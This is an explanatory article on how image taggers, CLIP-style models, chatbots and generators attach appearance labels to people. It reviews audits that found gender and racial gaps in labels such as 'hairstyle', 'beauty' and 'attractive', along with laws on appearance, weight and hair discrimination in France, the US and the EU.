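# Appearance labels in image models and discrimination based on physical appearance

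## Appearance labels, the systems that produce them, and appearance discrimination

Appearance labels are words or phrases that a computer system attaches to a picture of a person to describe the person's hair, body size, face or attractiveness. For *Diagnosing Gender Bias in Image Recognition Systems* (2020), Schwemmer, Knight and colleagues submitted the official portraits of two members of the United States Congress to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns a short list of labels for any picture. The labels for Representative Lucille Roybal-Allard included "smiling", "television presenter" and "black hair". The labels for Senator Steve Daines included "official", "businessperson" and "spokesperson".

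Both people were members of Congress photographed in the same kind of formal portrait. The label "television presenter" is wrong but "black hair" is correct, so errors don't fully explain the difference between the lists. Lockhart (2020), a co-author of the study, explains in *Gender bias in image labeling systems* that many words would fit any picture but the service returns only a few, so every label can be correct while the choice of labels still differs between women and men.

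People also treat one another differently because of looks, which psychologists and economists have studied for decades. Writers on image models often cite this research to argue that uneven labels do harm. Whether that research applies to image labels depends partly on how the labels are produced and partly on what a given label means about the person in the picture.

### How four kinds of system produce labels

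An image tagger, such as the Google service, assigns labels from a fixed vocabulary. Its developers train a neural network on a large number of labeled pictures. The network takes in a picture's pixels and outputs a confidence score for every label in the vocabulary, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the picture matches that label. Training adjusts the network so that the high scores go to the labels each picture already has. When the service tags a new picture, it returns only the labels that reach a minimum score, called the threshold.

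A label's confidence score is roughly a forecast of how widely people will agree with the label. When Schwemmer and colleagues had crowd workers check Google's labels, a larger share of workers accepted the labels with higher scores. It is easy to misread "Beauty, 0.90" as meaning that someone is ninety per cent beautiful, or that beauty is the main thing in the picture.

A threshold can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in labels. Suppose, for illustration, that "hairstyle" scores 0.78 on every portrait of a woman and 0.72 on every portrait of a man with just as much hair. With a threshold of 0.75, all the women get the label and none of the men do. The difference in scores can come directly from the training pictures. Schwemmer and colleagues give the example of a training set in which every man wears a suit and no woman does. A tagger trained on it might give "suit"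 a very low score whenever a picture contains long hair, and would then omit the label from a portrait of a long-haired woman in a suit.

A contrastive image-text model has no fixed vocabulary at all. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It has two halves, one for pictures and one for text, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that represents the input. The developers train the halves together on pictures and captions from the web. In a batch of *N* pictures with their *N* captions, training raises the similarity between the embeddings of the *N* true pairs and lowers it for the *N*² − *N* mismatched ones. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings *u* and *v*:

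cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

To label a picture, a user writes some candidate captions, for instance "a photo of a person with brown hair" and "a photo of a person with red hair", and computes the similarity of each to the picture. A standard formula then turns the similarities *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on into shares that add up to one:

share of caption *i* = exp(*s*ᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ/τ)

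Here τ is a constant that sets how strongly the shares favor the best match. The shares always add up to one, so some caption always ranks first. If a test offers only "an attractive person" and "an unattractive person", the model will assign one of them to any image, even one with no person in it. The label therefore depends on whoever wrote the captions as well as on the model.

Multimodal chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, accept a picture with a question and answer in prose. In a common design, one component divides the picture into patches and computes an embedding for each, and another converts these embeddings into a form that a language model can process alongside the question. The language model then produces its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. These systems have no fixed list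 of labels and usually no score or threshold. Whether an answer includes appearance words depends on the picture, the question and some chance. A user who asks for a description might get "a heavyset man with thinning hair", while one who asks about the same man's likely job might get nothing about his body. Counting labels therefore requires collecting many answers and deciding which phrases to count. Developers also train chatbots towards preferred answers, which can make remarks about bodies rarer without necessarily removing the associations behind them.

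Image generators work in the opposite direction, from words to a picture. In the widely used diffusion design, the system computes embeddings of the user's text, then starts from random noise and removes it in steps, using the embeddings to guide each step. A prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't specify the nurse's weight, hair or face, but the picture has to show them, so the generator fills them in from patterns in its training data. To measure how a generator links words to looks, researchers have to label the generated people afterwards, by hand or with another model, and any bias in that labelling affects the measurement.

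### Traits, judgements and inferred categories

"Brown hair", "beautiful" and "obese" are all appearance labels, but they make very different sorts of claim.

The label "brown hair" describes a visible trait that anyone can check against the picture. Researchers can therefore test fairly for uneven labeling by finding the women and men who do have brown hair and comparing how often a system mentions it for each group. Some visible traits are harder to check, including smiles. When a researcher on the congressional study tried to count the smiles in the portraits, many faces were borderline, such as those with a smirk or with bared teeth but no look of happiness. Schwemmer and colleagues advise researchers to avoid labels this ambiguous.

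"Beautiful" and "unattractive" are judgements that can't be verified from a picture. The most a researcher can do is ask a number of people and report how far they agree. If a system labels one group "beautiful" more often than another, there is no independent count of beautiful people to compare the figures with, so "the system is biased" has to mean something else, such as that its labels differ from those given by a particular set of raters. Some labels, such as "unprofessional hair", are judgements worded as if they described a trait. The hair-discrimination laws below exist largely because employers and schools have treated such judgements as plain description.

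"Overweight" and "obese" are categories that a system infers from a body. Unlike judgements such as "beautiful", they can be factually wrong, because they refer to something measurable. The usual medical definition for adults uses the body mass index, which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres; a value of 25 or more counts as overweight and 30 or more as obese. A photograph does not contain the person's weight, and usually not their height, so the label is a guess based on shape, clothing and camera angle. It also carries a medical claim about the person, which "brown hair" does not, and European law on biometric systems relies on a similar distinction.

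### Lookism, weight stigma and two kinds of harm

Lookism is unequal treatment of people because of their physical appearance. *Height and Weight Discrimination Is Prohibited in New York City* (NYC Commission on Human Rights, 2023) gives a typical example, an employer that hires only people of a certain body size for public-facing jobs.

Weight stigma is the devaluation and unequal treatment of people because of their body weight. It overlaps with lookism but also includes contempt that does not deprive the person of a job or a flat. A bill in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, describes a woman who came across a video in which workers at a pastry shop compared her to a whale and insulted her for being fat.

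Researchers who study harm from machine learning also distinguish representational harm from allocative harm. Representational harm comes from how a group is depicted or described. For example, a photo application might file a surgeon's staff portrait under "beauty" and "hairstyle" but her male colleague's under "professional". Allocative harm occurs when a group is denied a job, money, visibility or another good. A recruiting site would cause this kind of harm if it ranked an applicant lower because software had tagged her photograph "overweight".

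The labels on the congressional portraits raise a question of representational harm. A label such as "black hair" insults nobody, so the argument for harm rests on the pattern, in which labels focus on women's looks and men's jobs. Calling that pattern harmful requires accepting that it demeans women. Allocative harm takes less interpretation but more evidence, since it requires showing that somebody lost something and that the label was part of the reason.

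### Where the law forbids appearance discrimination

French law goes furthest of those described here. Article 225-1 of the Penal Code lists physical appearance among the prohibited grounds of discrimination. According to the Défenseur des droits, the independent public authority that handles complaints, discrimination is unlawful when someone is treated unfavourably for a reason that the law names, in a field that the law covers, such as employment, housing, education or access to goods and services. Intentional discrimination is a criminal offence (Préfecture du Calvados, *Face aux discriminations, la loi me protège*). According to the French human-rights league LDH (2024), the term "physical appearance" covers weight and height as well as looks in the aesthetic sense, which LDH concedes are subjective. LDH adds that it can extend to dress, as when an employer objects to a man's earrings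 or requires women to wear high heels. Face Equality International's *Know your rights in hospitality spaces in France* (2026) explains that people with facial disfigurements who meet with discrimination in places such as restaurants can rely on article 225-1 even if the disfigurement is purely cosmetic and may not count in law as a disability.

A broadly worded ground of discrimination does not guarantee a remedy. The woman in the pastry-shop case tried to file a discrimination complaint but was refused. The sponsors of the Assemblée nationale bill argue that such treatment seems normal partly because French law has no word for anti-fat prejudice (*grossophobie*). An earlier proposal would have named hair discrimination in the Penal Code, the labour code and the civil-service code. The Assemblée nationale report on that proposal argued that naming hair would not weaken protection for other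 aspects of appearance.

In the United States, the protections cover particular traits and come mostly from states and cities. Hair is the most widely protected trait. CROWN (Creating a Respectful and Open World for Natural Hair) Acts extend bans on racial discrimination to hair texture and natural styles. *NJ, NY cosmetology schools to teach twists and turns of Black hair* (Higgins, 2026) describes the New York and New Jersey versions as applying both at work and in public accommodations such as salons. From late summer 2026, hairdressing schools in both states must also teach the care of textured hair, and the state licensing exams will test it.

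The Economic Policy Institute's *Thirty states have passed a version of the CROWN Act* counts states from California, New York and New Jersey in 2019 to Pennsylvania, Rhode Island and Missouri in 2025. Only 27 of the thirty have fuller statutes, because Arizona and Kentucky rely on executive orders and Missouri's law covers only educational institutions. Pennsylvania's law adds hair texture and styles tied to racial and cultural identity to the state's Human Relations Act, according to the Commonwealth of Pennsylvania's *Governor Shapiro Signs CROWN Act into Law, Protecting Pennsylvanians from Hair-Based Discrimination*. A federal bill has gone to both houses of Congress, but neither has voted on it. The Economic Policy Institute, which campaigns for the bill, reports that more than 38.7 per cent of the country's Black women workers live in states without such a law. It also mentions a student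 in South Dakota, one of those states, whose school told them to cut off their locks or leave.

Far fewer places protect body size. The Michigan Legislature's *Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act* (1976) forbids employers from rejecting, dismissing or otherwise disadvantaging people because of height or weight, unless the employer can show that the job requires a certain size. A 2023 amendment added hair texture and styles such as braids, locks and twists to its definition of race. With limited exceptions, the act also forbids employers from asking job applicants about their height or weight, or making or keeping a record of that information. Software that labelled applicants' photographs "overweight" would seem to create something very like such a record, even if no recruiter acted on it.

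Northern Michigan University's *Elliott-Larsen Civil Rights Act* notes that there is little published case law on the weight clause in Michigan's law. It describes a 2010 case in which a county court found that a Hooters waitress had a valid claim after she was told to lose weight or lose her job. She was 5 feet 8 inches tall and weighed 132 pounds, which gives a body mass index of about 20, well below the medical threshold for overweight. The demand was almost certainly a judgement of her looks, but the law applied because she was told to lose weight.

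New York City added height and weight to its Human Rights Law, effective 26 November 2023. The NYC Commission on Human Rights enforces the rule in employment, housing and public accommodations, so it covers a landlord who refuses a tenant or a restaurant that turns away a diner because of their height or weight. Employers and businesses have limited exemptions, but landlords have none. Fisher Phillips' *Sizing Up Size Discrimination* records that Binghamton, also in New York State, adopted such protections earlier. None of these American laws makes attractiveness a protected ground. They do not prohibit an employer from choosing the more attractive of two candidates with the same build and hair, unless the preference hides discrimination on another ground, such as race or sex.

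The European Union's AI Act regulates systems that perform biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories on the basis of biometric data, such as measurements of the face or body. The European Commission's *Recital 16* lists hair colour, eye colour and tattoos among the possible categories, and excludes features that only serve another product, such as a filter that lets a shopper preview an item on her own face. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans these systems only if they use biometric data to infer a person's race, religious or philosophical convictions, politics, trade union membership, sexual orientation or sex life. Sorting people by eye or hair colour remains lawful, and labelling clothing and accessories does not count as biometric categorisation.

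The EU AI Act also has a class of high-risk systems, which are allowed but will have to meet extra duties. It includes biometric systems that infer other sensitive attributes under EU data-protection law, such as health. The European Commission's *Biometrics* page classes a system that infers disease from the way patients walk as high-risk, but not one that infers age or gender. It gives no example about body weight. "Obese" names a medical condition, so a system that inferred it from body measurements might well be high-risk. A system that inferred "brown hair" would not be, and "attractive" appears in neither the ban nor the examples. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025. A July 2026 amendment to the Act delayed the duties for high-risk biometric systems until 2 December 2027. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that this delay does not affect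 the bans.

### From labels to treatment

The French and American laws mostly concern cases in which someone has treated a person worse than others. A label on a photograph is not yet such treatment, but it might lead to it if an employer filters candidates by the label or a search engine ranks pictures by it. The label might also influence people who read it, by encouraging them to regard a woman chiefly as a body (objectification) or to credit a good-looking man with unrelated virtues (the attractiveness halo). In these cases the labels would be among the causes of discrimination, and correcting them would help some people.

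But the same labels could arise without this effect. Taggers learn from pictures and words that people produced, and if people comment on women's hair and men's jobs, a tagger will tend to do the same. Its output would then reflect an existing habit, and correcting the output would not change that habit. Schwemmer and colleagues lean towards the view that the labels do have an effect. They borrow from sociology the idea of an "amplification process", in which beliefs about the status of women and men spread into new areas of life, and they count image recognition as an example. Their measurements establish that the labels differ, but finding out whether anyone treats a woman worse because of the labels requires evidence about people as well as machines.

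## Audits of commercial image tagging services

Technology companies sell online access to image taggers, and anyone with an account can submit pictures and get labels back. Outsiders can't inspect the training pictures or the model, so auditors must rely on the labels. They choose pictures that are as alike as possible apart from who is in them, and check whether the labels differ. Most of the audits below tested the services between about 2018 and 2021. The companies have changed their products since, so the figures describe older versions.

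### Two sets of pictures from Congress

Schwemmer and colleagues used the official portraits of members of the 115th Congress (2017 to 2019) and 198,170 images that the members posted on Twitter between January 2017 and June 2018. The Twitter images are more like the material social scientists usually collect, but differences in their labels could simply reflect what different members chose to post. The portraits remove most of that doubt because nearly all of them show a single person in business clothes, looking at the camera in front of a plain background, and everyone in them has the same job and the same reason for being photographed.

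To check whether Google Cloud Vision's labels were correct, the researchers sampled 9,250 tweeted images, favouring those with rare labels and those from members of under-represented groups. They paid crowd workers $15 an hour to look at 30 images each, with five possible labels per image. Some were Google's own labels for that image, and the others were chosen at random from Google's labels for different images. At least three workers judged every image. They mostly accepted Google's labels and rejected the random ones. The check covered only labels with a confidence score of 0.75 or more, so it does not show how accurate the lower-scoring labels were.

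A service can give correct labels and still overlook people. Schwemmer and colleagues use the term identification bias for a system's tendency to detect people of one group less often than people of another. They tested a separate Google feature for it that, at the time, located people in a picture and marked each as a man or a woman. The feature detected only 85.8 per cent of the men and 75.5 per cent of the women in the portraits, although each portrait contained one person who filled most of the frame.

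The gap was wider in the tweeted images, where the feature found 45.3 per cent of the men that the crowd workers had seen and 25.8 per cent of the women. False detections were rare for both, at 2.3 per cent or less. The Twitter figures are harder to interpret than the portrait figures because women and men may have stood at different distances from the camera or in different sorts of crowd. The workers also judged gender by eye, so the figures compare people by perceived gender, which may differ from their gender identity.

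### How a label can be true and biased at once

Content bias is unevenness in which true labels a system picks for each group. Google returned an average of only 5.3 labels per image in the study. To decide whether the choice of labels is biased, Schwemmer and colleagues use a standard called conditional demographic parity. It requires that, among pictures with the same content, the service returns a label equally often for each group. For suits, the requirement is:

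P("suit" returned | suit in picture, woman) = P("suit" returned | suit in picture, man)

P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given that". If fewer women than men wear suits, the service can return "suit" less often for women overall and still meet the standard. It fails if it omits the label more often for women in suits than for men in suits, even if every label it returns is correct.

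The researchers could apply the standard only to hair, the one feature of the portraits they could count well enough. Two per cent of the women's portraits showed no hair because of hats. Three per cent of the men were completely bald, and another 7 per cent had hair only at the sides. Counting both groups of men as hairless favours the service, because it widens the gap between women and men. On that count, 98 per cent of the women and 90 per cent of the men had visible hair, so hair was still only about 1.1 times as common among the women (98/90 ≈ 1.09).

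Google returned the label "hairstyle" for more than half of the women but only a tiny percentage of the men. If it had labelled men with hair at the same rate as women, at least 46 per cent of all the men would have received the label.

Schwemmer and colleagues found similar gaps for "hairstyle", "brown hair" and "black hair". The gap for "hairstyle" might be partly because the word suits long or carefully arranged hair, and no congressman in the set had long hair. That explains the gaps for "brown hair" and "black hair" much less well, since those labels are just as true of a short cut. Schwemmer and colleagues also note that "short hair" and "bald" did not appear among the labels, so the service had no label for men that would have balanced "long hair" for women.

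The figures for the label "smile" suggest gender bias but do not measure its size reliably. By hand count, 91 per cent of the congresswomen and 86 per cent of the congressmen were smiling. Google gave the label to over 90 per cent of the women and under 25 per cent of the men, so on these figures it labelled nearly every smiling woman and at most three in ten smiling men. Only an enormous counting error could explain the whole gap. But many of the smiles were borderline, and age, nationality and dental health affect both how people smile and whether observers count the result as a smile. The women may also have smiled more broadly than the men, which a yes-or-no count would hide.

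Google also returned "beauty" disproportionately for women, but the standard can't be applied to a judgement.

### Comparing whole lists of labels

To find the labels most closely tied to gender, Schwemmer and colleagues ran a chi-squared test on each one. The test compares the number of women and men who received a label (the observed counts, O) with the numbers expected if the label had nothing to do with gender (E). With the correction that the researchers used for small samples, the test statistic is:

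χ² = Σ (|O − E| − 0.5)² / E

A larger value means chance is a less plausible explanation. For women, the test picked out labels such as "beauty", "hairstyle" and "girl". For men, it picked out "gentleman", "white collar worker", "spokesperson" and "military officer". The only occupation label that women received more often than men was "television presenter".

Three of the researchers then sorted all the labels by hand into five categories. The team used negative binomial regression, a method for counts whose variance exceeds their mean, to estimate how many labels of each category a portrait would receive, controlling for the member's race, age and party. Portraits of women received an estimated 5.3 labels for physical traits and body, compared with 1.8 for portraits of men. For occupation, portraits of women received an estimated 3 labels, compared with 4.7 for portraits of men.

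The ratio of about three to one for physical traits is the study's best-known result, but it is weaker evidence of bias than the hair calculation. The regression accounts for who the members are but not for what their portraits show. Some of the women did have long hair, so "long hair" was an accurate label for them. Counting labels can also magnify a single feature, since one head of hair might produce "hairstyle", "long hair" and "brown hair". The hair calculation shows that the service treated the same content differently, and the regression shows that the pattern extends across the whole list of labels.

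Men also received more clothing labels than women did, while the labels for women focused on hair, face and body. The usual summary, that the service described women by their appearance and men by their work, is therefore imprecise, because clothing is also part of appearance.

The study found no substantial effect of ethnicity or party. The ethnicity result deserves some caution because the researchers recorded race only as white or non-white. If a service applied a label more often to one minority and less often to another, the two differences could cancel out.

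The researchers repeated the portrait test on Amazon Rekognition and Microsoft Azure Computer Vision and found the same general tendency, though the labels differed. Amazon's service returned "attorney" and "executive" for men, and "teen", "girl" and "kid" for women, although nobody in the set was younger than 34. Microsoft's was less accurate overall and returned "cake" and "kitchen" for portraits of women that contained neither. According to University College Dublin, where one of the researchers worked, none of the three services labelled any congressman "boy". *Evaluating CLIP* (2021) reports that CLIP, which is not a tagging service, also attached "brown hair" and "blonde" more often to congresswomen than to congressmen.

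The study's results for tweeted images are more worrying for researchers who use taggers as instruments. Google applied the label "girl" to about 5 per cent of the images that congresswomen tweeted and 1.5 per cent of those that congressmen tweeted. Women in Congress might have posted more pictures of children, or they might have posted more pictures of themselves, since Google also labelled the official portraits of adult congresswomen "girl". Researchers can't tell from the labels which explanation is right, and Schwemmer and colleagues conclude that Google's labels were too biased for studying gender differences in what politicians post.

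### Attractiveness labels by gender and race

Most of the congressional labels concern visible traits. *Fairness in Proprietary Image Tagging Algorithms* (Kyriakou, Barlas and colleagues, 2019) provides fuller evidence on judgements such as "attractive". It compares six services on pictures from the Chicago Face Database, which psychologists made for research on stereotyping and attraction. The 597 photographs are even more uniform than the congressional portraits, showing Asian, Black, Latino and white adults aged 18 to 40 in the same grey T-shirt and neutral pose. Clothing, setting and occupation therefore can't explain any difference in the labels.

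The researchers grouped each service's labels by theme. One theme was judgements of looks, and some services returned these labels far more often than others.

| Service | Different labels returned | Labels judging looks | Pictures with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Rekognition | 32 | none | none |
| Google Cloud Vision | 48 | beauty | 5% |
| Imagga | 54 | attractive, cute, handsome, pretty, sexy | 98% |
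| Microsoft Computer Vision | 71 | none | none |
| IBM Watson | 75 | none | none |
| Clarifai | 95 | attractive, cute, fine looking, pretty, sexy, strange | 72% |

Three of the six services returned no labels judging people's looks, so a general-purpose tagger can be useful without such labels. Google's service returned the label "beauty" for 32 people, all women.

Kyriakou and colleagues calculated the share of Clarifai's and Imagga's labels for each picture that judged the person's looks, and tested whether it varied with gender and race. Both services gave more of these labels to women than to men. Gender accounted for 44 per cent of the variation between pictures for Clarifai and 13 per cent for Imagga, while race accounted for 7 and 4 per cent. Clarifai gave Black people fewer such labels than it gave the other three racial groups, and Imagga gave Asian people more than the others. The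 differences by race also varied between women and men, but this accounted for only 1 or 2 per cent of the variation.

Clarifai returned "cute", "pretty", "sexy" and "attractive" only for women, and it gave men more labels for character. It applied "intelligence" to 55 people, 53 of them men. All 597 people had been asked to look neutral, so nothing in the photographs seems to justify that split.

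Imagga gave 98 per cent of the pictures a label that judges looks, so the presence of such a label conveys almost nothing about the person. The service was also very bad at recognising women. Its labels indicated a man in 465 of the pictures and a woman in one, although 307 of the people were women. For the paper's three example photographs, of an Asian woman, a Black woman and a white woman, Imagga returned both "man" and "handsome" each time.

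Kyriakou and colleagues consider it unfair that women received more attractiveness labels, and "even more disturbing" that Black people received fewer from Clarifai. Both complaints may be justified, but they depend on different views of the label. Receiving it less often is an advantage if "attractive" reduces people to their looks, but a loss if it is a compliment. Counting labels can't show which view is right, and the answer may depend on how the labels are used. In a dating application, fewer "attractive" labels might mean fewer introductions, whereas on a professional networking site a woman might prefer not to receive the label at all.

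The researchers refer to group fairness, the idea that a system should make errors at similar rates for different groups, but "attractive" has no correct answer against which to count errors. In *What makes an image tagger fair?* (2019), the same research centre asked people to compare the fairness of machine-made and human-made labels for use on a dating site. They generally judged the human-made labels fairer, but preferred the machine-made ones for pictures of attractive white people.

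The race results help explain the congressional study's null finding, and the two studies do not strictly conflict. Clarifai's results set one minority apart and Imagga's another, in opposite directions, which a comparison of white with non-white people could easily miss. The congressional study also counted mostly labels for visible traits, whereas the race differences here are in labels that express judgements.

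In *Beyond Algorithmic Bias*, Papakyriakopoulos and Mboya (2021) found differences by race in a much larger test of another Google product, the search engine's "search by image" function. It returns one short description of an uploaded picture, along with similar pictures and links. They submitted 24,100 photographs of faces, each in a full and a cropped version. An algorithm had assigned each person's race, age and gender, with a human check. The function used more words about physique and other external features for people who were not white, and described their beauty in exoticising terms. It more often used words about character and social status for white men. The photographs came from the open web and differed in pose, background and expression. As with the tweeted images, this makes it harder to separate the function's bias from differences between the photographs than in a test on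 uniform portraits.

### The same faces in different places

The 597 original portraits show people in grey T-shirts against a white background, which is rare in everyday photos. In *To “See” is to Stereotype*, Barlas, Kyriakou and colleagues (2020) cut the people out and pasted each of them into eight scenes, producing 4,776 new pictures. Four scenes had feminine associations, such as a wedding dress shop and a baby's nursery, and four had masculine ones, such as a mechanic's garage and a sports bar. Crowd workers rated the scenes from 0 (feminine) to 10 (masculine). The dress shop had a median rating of 0 and the garage 9, but the kindergarten and university classrooms both had a neutral median of 5.

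The team submitted the pictures to five services in December 2019 and counted a picture as "woman" if it received more feminine than masculine labels. By this measure, Clarifai identified women in 128 of the original photographs. The number rose to 370 when the same faces appeared in the dress shop, well above the true figure of 307, and fell to 17 when they appeared in the garage. Amazon's service mostly stopped returning gendered labels once there was a background. It identified no women in the garage, compared with 329 in the originals.

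In this experiment, the faces stayed the same and only the scene changed, so the scene must have caused the change in the labels. The congressional study could not support a causal claim like this. The network had evidently learned to associate places with genders, much as Schwemmer and colleagues suppose a tagger might associate suits with men.

The background scene also affected the share of Clarifai's labels that described a person's attractiveness, character, emotion or occupation. Barlas and colleagues combined these into one group of "abstract" labels, so the study gives no separate figures for attractiveness by race and gender. Abstract labels made up about 19 per cent of Clarifai's labels for women in the original photographs and 22 per cent in the dress shop, where the figure for men was 18 per cent. In the garage, the share dropped to about 5 per cent for both. Part of the drop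 is probably due to the limited number of labels each service returns. A garage is full of objects, so labels such as "toolbox" may displace labels such as "pretty". Audits that use blank backgrounds may therefore overstate how often a tagger would label someone's looks in an ordinary snapshot.

The backgrounds affected some groups more than others. Clarifai's descriptions of Black people changed more than those of some or all other groups in six of the eight scenes. Amazon's descriptions of women changed more than those of men in all eight, and its descriptions of Asian people changed most in seven. Barlas and colleagues used only one photograph for each scene, and some of the pasted pictures looked artificial, so the results for any single scene might not hold for other photographs of the same kind of place.

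The researchers see a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. Clarifai was the best of the five services at inferring gender overall, but its labels were also the most consistent with human stereotypes. A comparison of five products is weak evidence for a general rule. The trade-off also arises only if a tagger has to infer gender, and Google decided in early 2020 that its tagger should not.

### Google's removal of gender labels

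On 20 February 2020, The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* reported that Google had emailed developers to announce that Cloud Vision would replace labels such as "man" and "woman" with "person". In VentureBeat's *Google Cloud AI removes gender labels from Cloud Vision API*, a spokesperson explained that "a person's gender cannot be inferred by appearance" and cited the company's principle of avoiding unfair bias. Barlas and colleagues were working on their study at the time and dropped Google from it because of the change.

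Google had removed an offensive label before. Kyriakou and colleagues recount that in 2015 Google Photos labelled a picture of a Black software engineer and a friend "gorillas". The company apologised, and in 2018 it announced its solution, which was to remove that label from the system.

Removing a label prevents some harm. A service that no longer returns "man" or "girl" can't call a woman with short hair a man or a member of Congress a girl. The change is a clear improvement for transgender and non-binary people, whom these services forced into one of two categories.

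Google's removal of gendered words from its labels is unlikely to do much about content bias. Labels such as "hairstyle", "beauty" and "businessperson" remain because they contain no word for gender. Deleting a word from the output also doesn't change what the network has learned. If long hair lowered the score for "suit" before the change, it would still do so afterwards, unless Google also retrained the model. Barlas and colleagues similarly argue that the removal does not comprehensively solve the underlying problem.

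During the Covid pandemic, data scientists at the marketing agency Wunderman Thompson submitted self-portraits of people in face masks to services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. According to VentureBeat's *Researchers discover evidence of gender bias in major computer vision APIs*, the services more often mistook the masks for "duct tape" or "fashion accessories" on women, and for "beards" or "facial hair" on men. The test was informal, and some of the errors are partly understandable, since a dark shape on a man's chin is more likely to be a beard. But the test illustrates how labels can differ by gender even without the words "man" and "woman".

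The change also made Google's service harder to audit. The detection figures of 75.5 and 85.8 per cent depended on a feature that marked people as women or men, so outsiders can no longer collect such figures in the same way. Outsiders can still compare how the service applies the label "hairstyle" to women and men if they supply each person's gender themselves.

Other companies kept the feature. *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025) lists gender among the attributes that Amazon Rekognition's facial analysis returns, and notes that Amazon, unlike Microsoft, lets any account holder use its face functions. Researchers still use these functions. *Invisible in Search?* (2025), an audit of how Google's image search represents Holocaust victims, used Rekognition to count the women in the results, citing earlier work that found it comparable to human judgement. Facial analysis infers gender far more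 accurately than labelling, which is a separate function, so the error rates of one shouldn't be assumed for the other.

### Later tests

The closest thing to a recent re-test is *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (Rondina, Vinci and colleagues, 2025), which covers Clarifai and Amazon and comes from a 2023 conference. It uses 400 photographs, half of people with Down syndrome and half of people without it, with equal numbers of women and men. Clarifai returned 20 labels for each picture. Across the whole set, it gave 316 labels about looks to women and 135 to men, or about 1.6 per woman and 0.7 per man. It returned "sexy" only for people whom its own gender function had classed as female. Labels about education went mostly to men.

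Kyriakou and colleagues had found the same pattern in Clarifai several years earlier, using different photographs. The new photographs were less uniform because they came from stock-image sites, web searches and a collection of famous people's faces, so some of the gap may be due to how the women had dressed and posed. Amazon's labels remained mostly descriptive, such as "jeans" and "hat", as in the earlier audit. Labels about looks differed little between people with and without Down syndrome. However, Amazon's gender function was correct for 85 per cent of the men with the syndrome, compared with 94 per cent of the other men.

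In July 2026, Ferreira and Valença published *Towards Design Justice and Gender Perspectives*, which audits Amazon Rekognition, Google's Vision AI and Face++, a Chinese face-analysis service. They compared the companies' documents with a list of 19 recommended practices. They credit Google for removing gender labels and criticise the other two companies for disclosing little about their training data. They did not submit any pictures to the services, so the audit offers no evidence on whether Google's service still returns "hairstyle" mainly for women. They also cite *Who is a scientist?*, a 2025 article by Mohammadi and colleagues on gender and racial bias in Google Vision AI.

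No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat the congressional test on the current versions of the three services. The test would be cheap to repeat because the portraits are in the public domain and the researchers released their materials. The ratio of 5.3 to 1.8 describes Google Cloud Vision before February 2020, and it is unknown whether the gap has since narrowed.

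## Tests of models that match images with text

Contrastive image-text models are easier to study than commercial taggers. OpenAI released the trained CLIP models, and other groups have released hundreds of similar ones. Researchers can therefore choose which words to match against the pictures, see the exact score for every picture and repeat a test on the same model years later.

### CLIP and the members of Congress

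In *Evaluating CLIP*, OpenAI's researchers ran a version of Schwemmer and colleagues' congressional test on CLIP, with two lists of candidate labels. One held 300 occupations, and the other combined the labels that Google's, Amazon's and Microsoft's taggers had returned for the pictures.

CLIP users normally keep only the label with the largest share for each picture. The researchers instead kept every label above a threshold, trying both 4 per cent and 0.5 per cent. Since a picture's shares add up to 100 per cent, at most 25 labels can each have 4 per cent, and at most 200 can each have 0.5 per cent.

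With the combined list, CLIP assigned "brown hair" and "blonde" significantly more often to women, and "executive" and "doctor" significantly more often to men. The only occupations it assigned more often to women were "newscaster", "television presenter", "newsreader" and "judge". This pattern is very similar to Google's, but it is not fully independent evidence, because CLIP could choose only from words that the three taggers had already returned for these pictures.

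At the 0.5 per cent threshold, CLIP also gave women labels such as "executive" and "military person", which only men had received at 4 per cent. Those labels no longer distinguished the two groups, and the words that set men apart now included "suit" and "tie". The words that described women at 4 per cent were still uncommon for men at 0.5 per cent. The choice of threshold could therefore affect whether a researcher reports that CLIP describes men by their work (at 4 per cent) or by their clothes (at 0.5 per cent), but at both thresholds it labelled women's looks more often than men's.

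The list of occupations gave sensible results at a threshold of 4 per cent, where "lawmaker", "legislator" and "congressman" ranked highest for both women and men. At 0.5 per cent, "nanny" and "housekeeper" appeared for women, and "prisoner" and "mobster" for men. A search engine that ranks pictures for the query "nanny" has no threshold, so small differences in low scores can still determine which faces come first, even though no sensible product would display labels with such low scores.

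The list of labels matters as much as the threshold. In another test, the researchers gave CLIP 10,000 pictures from FairFace, a public collection of face photographs, with labels for race and gender plus some insulting ones, such as "thief" and "gorilla". CLIP put 29.5 per cent of people aged 10 to 19 into a criminal or animal category. When the researchers added the label "child", the figure fell to 14.7 per cent. For people in their fifties, it fell only from 19.1 to 18.6 per cent.

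One word can do this because a new label adds a term to the denominator of the formula for the shares, so the shares of all the old labels shrink by the same factor. The old labels keep their order, but the new one may rank above them all, and some old labels may drop below a fixed threshold. Appearance labels should behave the same way. Suppose someone added "brunette" to a list that already had "brown hair". The new word would take a large share in pictures of brown-haired women, and "brown hair" might fall below the threshold for many of them. The measured gender gap in "brown hair" would then shrink, even though the model had not changed.

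### Blond hair on women and men

*Evaluating CLIP* doesn't report how many of the women and men in Congress had blond or brown hair, so part of the gap could reflect real differences in hair colour. A fairer test needs pictures of people whose hair colour is known. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) ran such a test in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, using 194 downloadable models, from OpenAI's original CLIP to newer families such as SigLIP 2.

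The researchers used CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled by hair colour and gender. Each model had to match every face to a caption about blond hair, such as "a photo of a person with platinum blonde hair", or to one about another hair colour. The researchers computed accuracy separately for blond women, blond men, other women and other men, and reported the lowest of the four. Accuracy is usually lowest for blond men, the rarest group in the collection.

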